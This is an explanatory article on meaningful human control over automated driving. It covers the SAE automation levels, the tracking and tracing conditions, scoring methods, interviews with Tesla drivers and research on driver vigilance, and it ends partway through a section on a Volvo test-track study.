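# Designing automated vehicles and traffic systems for meaningful human control

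## What does meaningful human control mean for a vehicle that drives itself?

Meaningful human control is the principle that people and institutions, rather than software, should stay in control of an automated system and answerable for what it does, even when nobody operates it directly. In road traffic, it applies to cars that steer themselves, driverless fleets and the control rooms that manage traffic. Such control is difficult to achieve even when a driver sits behind the wheel to supervise. The law treats her as the driver, and the brake pedal works. But if the car has driven without trouble for an hour, she may have stopped watching the road closely, and she may never have learned which obstacles its sensors miss. When one of those obstacles appears, she may well be unable to prevent a crash.

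In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) describe how people who supervise intelligent systems can lose track of their own role and become unable to steer the outcome, while remaining "in-the-loop" on paper or liable in court. The team of engineers, philosophers and psychologists, most of them at Delft University of Technology, also points out that people remain involved in driving when it is automated, but the demands on them change. Some move from the driver to designers, regulators and remote supervisors, and some are new.

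### Who drives, who watches and who steps in

The usual vocabulary for automated cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE International is an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the human and the system divide the driving while the system is on. In the table, "fallback" means stepping in when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle.

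| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system (one of the two each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
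| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 2, the driver must supervise the car at all times. At Level 3, the system takes over this monitoring, but the user has to respond when the car issues a takeover request, after which the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. At Level 4, the people on board are passengers, and the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop if it cannot continue. The levels describe features rather than whole cars, so one car may offer a Level 2 motorway assistant and a Level 4 parking function.

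The "conditions" column refers to the *operational design domain*: the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other circumstances in which a system is designed to work. One feature might drive only on freeways with controlled access, in slow traffic, in fair weather and between clear lane markings. By SAE International's definitions, Level 3 and Level 4 features monitor these limits themselves and refuse to engage outside them. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver decides whether using the feature is appropriate, which she can only do well if she knows its limits. How hard a system is to engineer also depends a good deal on its domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed, fixed courses have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

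A level is a statement of the manufacturer's design intent. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could establish a vehicle's level, and a person's lapses do not change it. A driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver, and a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still responsible for the fallback. This is reasonable for a classification that imposes no requirements, but it means that a level defines a person's job without establishing whether she can do it.

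The standard also avoids the word "control", except when referring to the regulation of steering and speed. SAE International strongly discourages the everyday use ("the driver has control") because the word's technical, legal and popular meanings differ. It asks anyone who does use the word to specify what the control system is and who has authority over what. It is reasonable to ask the same of a theory of meaningful human control.

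Philosophers and engineers sometimes use the other terms differently too. SAE uses "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5. Santoni de Sio and colleagues also use it for Levels 1 and 2, and elsewhere for the whole arrangement of drivers, policy makers, traffic rules and technology. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, gave Tesla's Autopilot as an example of a "dual-mode" system. Autopilot was a Level 2 product, whereas SAE defines a dual-mode vehicle as one that can complete whole trips without a driver. Readers can therefore easily mistake a claim about supervised cars for one about driverless cars. In March 2026, SAE International's website still listed the April 2021 edition of the standard, while the equivalent international text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021),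 carries the status "to be revised".

### From autonomous weapons to cars

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets after launch without further human intervention. Critics objected that such machines could not make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as that between civilians and combatants. Some held that letting a machine make life-and-death decisions is wrong in itself, and many feared that nobody would be answerable for an unlawful killing. Article 36, a British campaigning organisation, condensed these worries into the principle that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should ultimately remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and thus morally responsible for them. In 2015 an open letter published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a ban on "offensive autonomous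 weapons beyond meaningful human control". Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk signed it, along with about a thousand researchers in AI and robotics.

The principle of meaningful human control won wide support before anyone had explained in detail what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to explain it and turn it into design requirements that would also apply to civilian machines. They observed that transport accidents affect people's lives as much as military operations do.

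The idea of meaningful human control could have been carried over more literally from the weapons debate. *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* draws three requirements for the human operator from that debate: she makes informed, conscious decisions, she knows enough about the lawfulness and context of an action, and she has proper training. These requirements are reasonable for a supervising driver, but a driverless taxi has no operator to meet them. Santoni de Sio and colleagues note that the 1949 Geneva and 1968 Vienna conventions on road traffic started from a similar notion of control, in which one operator can directly steer the machine.

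Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned instead to moral philosophy, where people had long asked what kind of control over an action makes someone responsible for it. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed *guidance control*, which sets two conditions on the mental process that leads to an action. First, the process has to be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act otherwise and to act on it. Someone with agoraphobia fails this condition if he sees a stranger in the street who needs help and agrees that he ought to go out, but cannot. Second, the process has to be the person's own, meaning that she sees the effects of her decisions in the world, sees that others may praise or blame her for them, and has good evidence for both views. A victim of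 brainwashing fails this condition because the reasons her behaviour responds to are somebody else's.

This theory suits machines because it does not rely on a special human power to act outside the chain of causes. Handing part of a decision to a device therefore does not by itself remove anyone's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could treat the automated system as part of the process through which people act, and apply the two conditions to that larger process.

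### Tracking and tracing

The *tracking condition* adapts the idea of responsiveness to reasons. It requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, and they ask for responsiveness that people can demonstrate and verify, however many layers of software and hardware separate a person from the outcome.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it brings a test with it. Let *P* stand for "there is a pedestrian ahead". A car's perception tracks *P* if two conditionals hold:

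- if *P* were true, the system would register a pedestrian;
- if *P* were false, it would not.

The system must track people's reasons in the same robust way. The car yields to the pedestrian if the relevant people want it to, and it would behave differently if their reasons were different. A good record is not enough to show that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

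Suppose a small automated shuttle cannot deal safely with cyclists. On a lane closed to cyclists, it can still meet the tracking condition, because the road authority has removed the situations in which the shuttle would act against the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves suggest separate lanes. On a mixed street, the same shuttle with the same software fails the condition, because it does not respond to the strong reason to give way to a cyclist. A vehicle may also fail because it misperceives its surroundings, as in the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, when the system mistook a white truck for a piece of the sky.

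The condition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose reasons count. For road traffic, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose that the vehicle should always obey the traffic rules set by public authorities, sometimes follow the unwritten conventions of the road, and possibly not follow an individual driver's private interpretation of either. They accept that this is a choice about values on which people can disagree, and that a system under meaningful human control can still serve a bad purpose.

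Ownership becomes the *tracing condition*, which requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both the system's capabilities and their own responsibility for its behaviour. The original formulation is slightly weaker and requires only that the person be "in the position to understand" these things. Tracing is familiar from cases of drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her earlier decision to drink when she knew she would drive. The extension to several people with a machine between them is new.

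A driver satisfies the tracing condition if, for example, she has learned that her adaptive cruise control may fail to keep its distance in a curve, and accepts that she would be responsible for a collision there. The condition fails when these two kinds of understanding are split between different people and nobody has both. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe manufacturers that know the limits of their system, or of the drivers who will use it, and shift all responsibility to the buyer through terms and conditions. The buyer knows that she is responsible but badly overestimates the car, or her own ability to take over.

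Failures like this one can open a *responsibility gap*, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm because automation stood between people and the outcome. There are several kinds of responsibility gap, and *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) treats avoiding them as the purpose of meaningful human control.

Tracing matters before a crash as well as after it. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, it should ensure that someone along the chain is able and motivated to prevent the harm. They infer that operators ought to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they should, and that designers ought not to make that check unduly difficult. For cars, they add training and licensing, and research into whether drivers can in practice do their part in the division of labour.

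### Control without a hand on the wheel

Human control is often described as having "a human in the loop", but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard this as too weak. The person in the loop may influence one part of the process but not another that matters more morally, or may have so little information that the job amounts to "pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase they take from the weapons debate. Even someone whose actions make a real difference may lack the psychological capacity to respond well, or may misjudge what the machine can do. Legislators cannot solve the problem simply by naming a responsible human. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a law that held someone responsible who had none of these would be unfair and hard for courts to enforce.

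An older account of control comes from traffic psychology, where John Michon divided the driver's work into three levels in 1985. At the strategic level, the driver decides whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. At the tactical level, the driver carries out manoeuvres in traffic, such as overtaking or choosing a speed. At the operational level, the driver makes split-second corrections to steering and braking. SAE International draws on the same division in its levels of automation, which describe how person and machine share the "dynamic driving task". This task includes the tactical and operational work but not the strategic.

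On this approach, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio paraphrase it, an agent controls a vehicle to the extent that it responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. They think this requires too little. A passenger who has typed in a destination would have some control over a car whose workings she neither understands nor influences. The approach also treats software and people as equivalent controllers, although only a person can be held responsible for a crash.

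Meaningful human control is not tied to any one of Michon's levels. A Level 2 driver with both hands on the steering wheel can still lack it if she has no idea when the system will fail. A road authority has some control if vehicles reliably respond to its speed limits, signals and lane closures, even though it never steers them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count designers, policy makers and even society as a whole among the possible controllers, because road signs and traffic norms reflect their intentions. They rank everyone's reasons on a "proximity scale" by how closely those reasons bear on what the vehicle does.

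If this many people's reasons count, the tracking condition could exclude very little, because almost any car that stops at red lights responds to somebody's reasons. The word "relevant" is meant to prevent that, as is the tracing condition, which still requires particular people with particular knowledge. But the theory does not list the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge this, calling it a control philosophy rather than an operational control theory. They also leave open who the relevant people are, whether the people whose reasons the system tracks must also be the ones who satisfy the tracing condition, and how much control a person needs before blame is fair.

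Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven introduced the two conditions as necessary conditions, which a system either meets or does not. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer to use them as criteria that a system can satisfy to varying degrees, so that a driver, a manufacturer and a road authority may each have some control over the same car.

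## How can one test whether a driving system is under meaningful human control?

If control comes in degrees, people who build, buy or approve a car will want to know how much there is and who has it. Since 2019, researchers have analysed a fatal crash to see whose reasons the car followed, scored people's knowledge and sense of responsibility, listed properties for designers to check, and searched interviews with Tesla drivers for signs of control. All of these tests come from Delft University of Technology, where several of the same researchers developed the theory, so the tests' broad agreement does not independently confirm that they measure the right thing.

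### Whose reasons did the car follow?

A single movement of a car can serve many reasons at once. When it steers right, it may be carrying out the driver's intention to leave the motorway, her plan to go home, and her wish to be rested for work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio built their proximity scale to sort such reasons, which must be done before one can judge whether the car tracks the relevant ones.

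Proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake or steer now, are at one end of the scale and correspond to Michon's operational level. Distal reasons, such as the plan to drive home, are further along, and laws, social norms and values are further still. Michon's model stops at the individual driver's plans. But the philosopher Joseph Raz had argued that rules are also reasons for action, since they coordinate and structure people's more immediate intentions much as plans do. The scale can therefore include a legislature's reasons as well as a driver's.

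A reason's place on the scale depends on time and complexity. Going home takes longer than braking, and it affects the car through many smaller intentions about turns, lanes and speeds. Only the order of the reasons matters, not the absolute distance. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars that obeys an operator on Earth with a delay of about 14 minutes. The operator's intention to steer away from a crater is still the most proximal reason, despite the delay.

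They applied the scale to a 2016 Tesla crash. A Model S was driving on Autopilot when a lorry crossed the road ahead. The car's sensors failed to recognise the lorry, the driver did not brake, and the collision killed him. Tesla argued that the car had behaved according to its limited capabilities, and that the driver had not been monitoring it properly despite several warnings to take the wheel.

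The car did well if judged only by the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have slowed if he had pressed the brake in time and handed back the steering if he had touched the wheel. This would be enough in a conventional car, where the driver turns his own plans into steering and braking. This driver had handed that work to Autopilot. He still intended to arrive safely, but in the moments before the crash neither he nor the car was acting on that intention.

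Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find two faults in the design. The car could not detect the lorry, and it could not detect that the driver was in no position to intervene. It therefore had no fallback strategy, such as slowing down gradually and stopping in the emergency lane after he failed to respond to its warnings.

The car's lack of a fallback for an absent-minded driver is better evidence of a tracking failure than the missed lorry. Neither a single crash nor a clean record is conclusive about tracking, but without a fallback the car will fail an absent-minded driver whenever it meets something it cannot see. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control, provided it makes the car respond better to the relevant reasons.

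The scale can also serve as a design tool. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a rule by which a car follows a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one, and otherwise follows the most proximal reason available. In one example, Lucy is steering by hand through fog and has not seen a wreck ahead. Her car swerves around it because she intends to get home safely. In another, John wants to drive past the same accident. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

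Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not necessarily recommend John's car, and they note that another rule could put the driver's freedom first. An evaluator can use the scale to identify which reasons a car followed and which it sacrificed, but she still has to decide whether the tradeoff was right.

Tracking has proved difficult to quantify. Simeon Calvert, a traffic engineer at Delft, and Mecacci tried to do so in 2020 with a simulated vehicle that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist on an urban road while balancing traffic safety against arriving on time. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that the equations needed assumptions where evidence was limited, for example about the influence of moral responsibility. The equations also had to omit some influences, such as society's changing view of acceptable risk.

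### Who understands the car and their own responsibility?

Testing for tracing means examining people rather than the car's behaviour. In 2019, Calvert and colleagues devised an "evaluation cascade" for this, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe. It covers four aspects:

- A: the exertion of operational control over the vehicle;
- B: the involvement of a human agent;
- C: that person's ability to understand and use the system;
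- D: that person's ability to understand their moral responsibility for it.

The evaluator scores every person involved from 0 to 5 on each aspect, A to D, and keeps the highest score for each aspect. The lowest of these four scores is the system's score for tracing.

A hypothetical Level 2 car has two people in the chain, the driver and an engineer who worked on its perception software. The driver has had no training and badly overestimates what the car can detect, but she fully accepts that she would be to blame for a crash. The engineer knows exactly which obstacles the car misses, but regards crashes as the driver's responsibility.

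| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Highest score | Running minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, operational control | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B, human involvement | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C, understanding of the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| D, understanding of own responsibility | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The car scores 4 out of 5, even though it clearly fails tracing because neither person has both kinds of understanding. The cascade combines the engineer's knowledge with the driver's sense of responsibility as if one person had both.

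The procedure, as Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it, has no step to prevent this. They justify taking the highest score by arguing that one person's perfect performance on an aspect may already guarantee control. That is plausible for each aspect separately, but the same person must have both the knowledge and the responsibility.

The remedy is simple. For each person, the evaluator takes the lower of the scores for C and D, and only then looks for the highest result among all the people. In the example, the driver and the engineer each get 1, and the car's final score falls from 4 to 1. Writing $C_i$ and $D_i$ for person $i$'s two scores, it is always true that

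$$\max_i \min(C_i, D_i) \;\le\; \min\left(\max_i C_i,\ \max_i D_i\right)$$

The left side is the corrected score for the two aspects, and the right side is the cascade's score. The cascade can therefore overstate tracing but never understate it. Aspects A and B can stay as they are, because the theory allows the person who satisfies the condition to be a designer who never drives the vehicle.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write of the same "(group of) persons" having both kinds of understanding, which could be used to defend the original procedure. A development team that reviews its own safety cases might well share both kinds. But this defence does not work for the example, because the driver and the engineer have never communicated.

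Calvert and colleagues applied the cascade to a vehicle that either a person or the automated system can drive. The vehicle scored 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement, and 2 for each kind of understanding, which gives a final score of 2. The flaw does not undermine this result, because correcting it could only lower the score. The low scores for understanding are consistent with a focus group in which 11 Dutch driving examiners told the Delft team that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure drivers understand the assistance systems in their cars.

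Another difficulty in this case is that the score of 5 for operational control seems to belong to the automated system, even though the evaluator is supposed to count only human agents. If she counted only humans, every driverless taxi would score close to 0 on aspect A and therefore overall. The cascade would then rule out control without hands on the wheel, which the theory was designed to allow.

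The scores are subjective judgements, so it helps that the cascade only ranks them. Averaging them would assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The procedure still assumes that a 4 for knowledge is equivalent to a 4 for responsibility. The order of the aspects does not affect the final score, but it shows the evaluator where control is lost.

The score also covers only tracing. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes it as a score for the presence of meaningful human control, which is too broad, because a car with a perfectly informed and conscientious designer could still drive into a lorry that everyone wanted it to avoid.

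### What can designers check in advance?

Designers need to find such problems before a crash, and they cannot learn from a low score what to change. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed, in *Meaningful human control*, four properties that any system in which people and AI interact should have. One example is an imaginary car that can complete a whole trip by itself while the driver supervises. She need not hold the wheel, but she must stay alert and take over when the car signals. The car does not monitor her, and its advertising emphasises its autonomy. The researchers call the car "conditionally automated", but by SAE International's definitions it is a Level 2 car because the driver must supervise constantly.

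One property is a *moral operational design domain*. An ordinary operational design domain covers the conditions in which a car can drive, and the moral version also covers whether it ought to drive in them. Designers would have to write down the relevant moral reasons, such as avoiding crashes, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence, and deal openly with conflicts between them. They could enforce some limits with geofencing, which confines a vehicle to a mapped area. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral boundaries to remain blurred, and want people to decide when the system should cross them.

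The people and the AI also need compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other. For example, the driver could assume that the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control, leaving nobody in control. The imaginary car already falls short here, because it does not monitor the driver and so cannot detect whether she is watching the road. Designers also have to decide how much detail each representation needs. To deal with a pedestrian, a car may need only his position and direction of movement, or it may also need his age and intentions.

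Another property is a balance between ability, authority and responsibility, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from work by the human factors researcher Frank Flemisch and his colleagues. Nobody should have more authority over a task than they are able to exercise, or more responsibility than authority. The driver of the imaginary car has full authority, because she can brake or steer at any time, and she is expected to answer for the result. But if her attention has drifted, or the car waits until the last second to alert her, her ability falls short of both, and formal authority does not make her any more able to act.

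The remaining property is a set of explicit links between what the AI does and what people decided. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should be aware of their responsibility at the time. After a crash, it should be easy to find the human decisions that led to it, so companies have to record decisions about design, use and policy. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. They reason that without such a record, an investigator could not confirm that everyone had acted responsibly, even if they had.

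They consider the properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. A regulator could therefore reject a car that completely lacks one of them, but could not approve a car just because it has them all. Each property also comes in degrees, and how much of it is enough depends on the case.

In 2024, Calvert and his colleagues published Operational Process Design, an approach to finding where in a system people can exercise control. It divides automated driving into subsystems and identifies who can improve each one. Designers, regulators and society do so from a distance through deliberate changes. Drivers improve through training and experience, and a vehicle that uses AI may learn to follow human reasons better.

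In 2025, Calvert proposed a framework meant for any autonomous system. It breaks the system into components and matches them with the people, organisations and processes that influence the system, closely or remotely. He derived its principles from related concepts and the literature on weapons, driving and healthcare, so the framework offers a way to organise an evaluation. Researchers would need to try it on real systems to show whether it distinguishes good control from bad. The hope that drivers gain control through experience also needs testing, because they may learn to pay less attention.

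### What did Tesla drivers report?

Interviews with Tesla drivers provide some evidence on this point. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 of 103 interviews with users of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, then an early-access version that also worked on city streets. They left out four interviews in German. The Zoom interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. Another project had collected the data, so nobody mentioned meaningful human control to the drivers.

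To assess tracking, Suryana and colleagues picked four safety features: automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance. A program searched the transcripts for passages in which related words, such as "emergency" and "braking", occurred close together. The researchers then judged whether the driver described the feature as working the way Tesla said it should, and whether the driver felt safe and trusted it. The first judgment represented the manufacturer's expectations, and the second represented the driver's.

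Lane departure avoidance and blind spot monitoring did well on both points in more than 80% of mentions. Emergency braking and collision warnings had mixed results. Some drivers credited them with preventing a crash, while others described braking for no visible reason or a failure to react to debris on the road. Sometimes a feature worked as intended and still made the driver uneasy, as when the car kept to its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles. Suryana and colleagues counted this as partial tracking.

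They based their criteria for tracing on Tesla's instructions. Drivers should know that they have to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel, be able to correct the car, and accept responsibility for it. The answers varied a good deal:

| Topic | What drivers described | Number of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Both hands on the wheel | 39 |
| Hands | One hand on the wheel | 13 |
| Hands | Depends on whether Autopilot or the Beta is driving | 16 |
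| Alertness | Depends on whether Autopilot or the Beta is driving | 26 |
| Readiness to correct the car | Depends on whether Autopilot or the Beta is driving | 28 |
| Responsibility | Agree that they must keep control and responsibility | 19 |

These figures count the drivers who raised each point, so they are not percentages of all users, and one driver may appear in several rows. Drivers tended to watch the Beta closely because they did not trust it. They tended to relax with Autopilot on the motorway because they trusted it. Some rested one hand on the wheel with just enough weight to satisfy the sensor. One driver said that he no longer paid full attention on familiar roads because he had become comfortable with the system. Another was sure that he would lose in court if he tried to blame Autopilot. Drivers seem able to accept responsibility without doing what it requires.

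Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully satisfies the requirements of meaningful human control. This is plausible, but their criteria are open to question. SAE International does not count emergency braking as driving automation, because it intervenes only briefly, and several remarks classified under lane departure avoidance praise Autopilot's continuous steering. The results for the four features are therefore only a rough guide to how well the car drives itself.

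The test for tracing is weaker still. Suryana and colleagues treated the driver as the accountable person because Tesla assigns her that role, but tracing is supposed to settle whether a manufacturer may shift responsibility to a buyer who does not understand the car. They judged the driver's knowledge by whether she knows and follows the instruction to stay alert and hold the wheel, whereas the theory requires her to understand what the car can and cannot do. Someone could recite all of Tesla's instructions without knowing that the car may miss a crossing lorry.

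There is also a problem with using a driver's feelings to measure tracking. An earlier analysis of the same interviews by Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, compared the two directly. They looked at accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane, and noted whether the car had done what the driver wanted and how the driver felt about it. Adding up their figures for the four tasks gives the following totals:

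| How the driver felt | Car followed the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Lacking trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to follow their reasons. It had also failed in 13 of the 54 cases in which they felt safe. Some of these drivers felt safe because they could step in. One kept his foot on the accelerator so that he could override sudden braking, and another braked when the car approached a stop sign too fast. Feeling unsafe is therefore a useful warning sign, but drivers may feel safe only because they trust themselves to compensate for the car's failures.

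Some of the classifications are debatable too. One driver liked that the car kept its indicator on throughout a lane change, which he said human drivers sometimes fail to do. Suryana and colleagues gave this as an example of a car not tracking the driver's reasons, although it is hard to see which of his reasons the car ignored. They did not report that a second person coded the passages independently, and in the 2025 study they recommend this for future work.

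Suryana and colleagues list other limitations. They recruited the drivers through online Tesla groups and personal referrals, and Tesla had selected the Beta users partly by their safety scores, so the sample may overrepresent enthusiasts and careful drivers. All the drivers used the same make of car, and some may have given the answers they thought they should. The analysis considered only drivers and the manufacturer, and only their expectations about safety.

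Interviews also have limits that a better sample would not remove. Drivers cannot report a silent failure, an automation error that comes with no warning, if they never noticed it. They can say that they are ready to take over, but not how long they would need. They can describe what the car did, but tracking also depends on what it would have done if their reasons had been different. Telemetry would help with the first two problems, and Suryana and colleagues recommend combining it with interviews. The third problem requires an experiment in which researchers vary people's reasons and keep everything else the same.

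### Is the theory clear enough to test?

Better data would not help much if the theory were too vague. Critics can fairly ask how anyone could test for tracking when the theory doesn't specify which reasons and people are relevant. Santoni de Sio and colleagues reply that this choice is mostly up to society, and that nobody could or should settle it once and for all. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio similarly offer the proximity scale as a common framework that at least lets people see what they disagree about.

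This is a reasonable defence of the theory. Traffic law also changes as a society's views change, and few people would want engineers to fix the priorities of road users permanently. But it limits what a test can establish, because two evaluators who start from different lists of relevant people may both apply the theory correctly and still reach opposite verdicts on the same car. In the Tesla study, a car that pleased its driver and met its manufacturer's specifications would have passed the tracking test even if it frightened every cyclist it overtook. Evaluators should therefore publish their list and their reasons for it before they look at the car's behaviour.

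Veluwenkamp raised a different problem in 2022. The tracking condition does not distinguish between two meanings of "reason". A *motivating* reason moves somebody to act, while a *normative* reason counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anybody. If a driver wants to overtake on a blind bend because she is late, being late is her motivating reason, but the risk to oncoming traffic is a strong normative reason to stay in lane. A car that tracked her motivating reason would overtake.

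Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons, and that designing it to track the wrong kind of reason is morally problematic. His criticism applies to much of the work on testing. Santoni de Sio and colleagues count all of a person's intentions, goals and plans as reasons, which comes close to describing motivating reasons. Suryana and colleagues cite Veluwenkamp and define reasons as considerations that justify how a system ought to behave, but measure them by how safe drivers felt.

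Defenders of the proximity scale might answer that the law corrects bad motives, since a car that ranks traffic rules above the driver's wishes would not overtake on the bend. That works as long as the rules are good. But a legislature can also act for bad reasons, and a car that followed its rules would be just as responsive to them. The story of John supports Veluwenkamp. The car stops because John ought to help the accident victims, even though he has no desire to.

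Veluwenkamp also argues that his conclusion commits the theory to a disputed position in ethics. If tracking is to help determine who is responsible, the reasons a car tracks must belong to some people and not others. But many versions of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, hold that everyone has the same reasons, such as a reason to minimise harm. On these versions, a car that tracked the driver's normative reasons would also track everyone else's, so tracking could not single her out as responsible. One possible reply is to use tracing, rather than tracking, to determine who is responsible. Tracking would then be a requirement on how the car behaves, and would do little to identify who should answer for it.

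A more practical complaint is that "meaningful human control" has too many meanings to guide design. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite critics who call the concept ill-defined or think it ignores the conditions in which people actually use a system. Calvert agrees that interpretations have been diverging. In the debate on weapons, one proposal requires predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, and a chance to intervene in time. Another lets humans keep a weapon within set limits, make every critical decision themselves, or supervise it throughout. A third centres on the operator, and Calvert objects that it leaves out the many other people who influence the system.

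These differences would change which real vehicles pass. Suppose a well-trained, attentive driver supervises a Level 2 car that often fails to detect cyclists. The car may pass a test of whether an informed operator can intervene in time. It fails the tracking condition if the evaluator looks only at the car's own behaviour. If the evaluator counts the driver as part of the system, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do, the system may meet that condition, provided the driver reliably brakes for every cyclist the car fails to detect. A driverless taxi would fail the operator test however well it responded to the people around it, because it has no operator on board.

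Calvert hopes that shared principles will bring the interpretations together. Until they do, a manufacturer that claims to have achieved meaningful human control should say which definition it used, where it drew the boundaries of the system, and whose reasons it considered.

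## Can people reliably watch over a system that rarely needs them?

A car that fails to detect some cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if its driver reliably brakes for the ones it misses. To do that, she has to watch the road, perhaps for years, when she almost never has to intervene, and then act within a second or two. Psychologists have studied similar work by radar operators, pilots, air traffic controllers and industrial plant staff since the 1940s. They have found several separate reasons why people do it badly, some of which become stronger as the machine improves.

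### Why attention fails

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime radar operators who overlooked submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in regular steps and had to report occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

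Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for the same decline in people who watched the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. The participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and reacted more slowly. They also rated monitoring as demanding and stressful.

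People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, even if they have only just started watching. In comments on a later study (Rice University, 2019), DeLucia treats people's poor record with occasional hazards as a separate problem from their decline over time. People miss rare hazards partly because they interpret what they see in light of what usually happens. If a car has braked correctly behind a thousand slower vehicles, its driver will take a shrinking gap as the start of another correct stop, and she will nearly always be right.

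*Complacency* concerns how often the operator checks the system. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviews the research and describes automation complacency as a drop in performance caused by inadequate monitoring of an automated system. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial control, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. Operators are less complacent in simple tasks, and they are worse at detecting failures when the system seldom fails.

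A driver can also lose *situation awareness*, meaning she no longer keeps track of the traffic around her and what the automation is doing. Human factors researchers describe this as being "out of the loop". *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses definitions by Natasha Merat and her colleagues. A driver is *in* the loop if she physically controls the car and monitors the situation, and *on* the loop if she monitors without physically controlling the car. If she does not monitor, she is *out* of the loop, even with her hands on the wheel. Merat and her colleagues describe these as levels on a continuum of engagement.

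In a 1983 paper on industrial control rooms, "Ironies of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. Those tasks usually include taking over when the automation fails, often in the hardest conditions, and operators are out of practice because the machine does the everyday work. A later meta-analysis of 18 studies from process control, supervisory control and aviation fits her argument. More automation improved routine performance, but operators became less aware of the situation and had more trouble recovering from failures.

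These problems need different remedies. A break may restore a tired driver's vigilance, but it won't help an alert driver who believes the car is about to brake.

### Looking without expecting to act

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) distinguished failing to watch the road from watching it without expecting to act. They ran three experiments with 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. Each participant supervised a car that steered itself perfectly or almost perfectly while following a robot-controlled lead vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the lead vehicle swerved around an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag in the lane. The participant had about three seconds, or 60 metres, before reaching the object.

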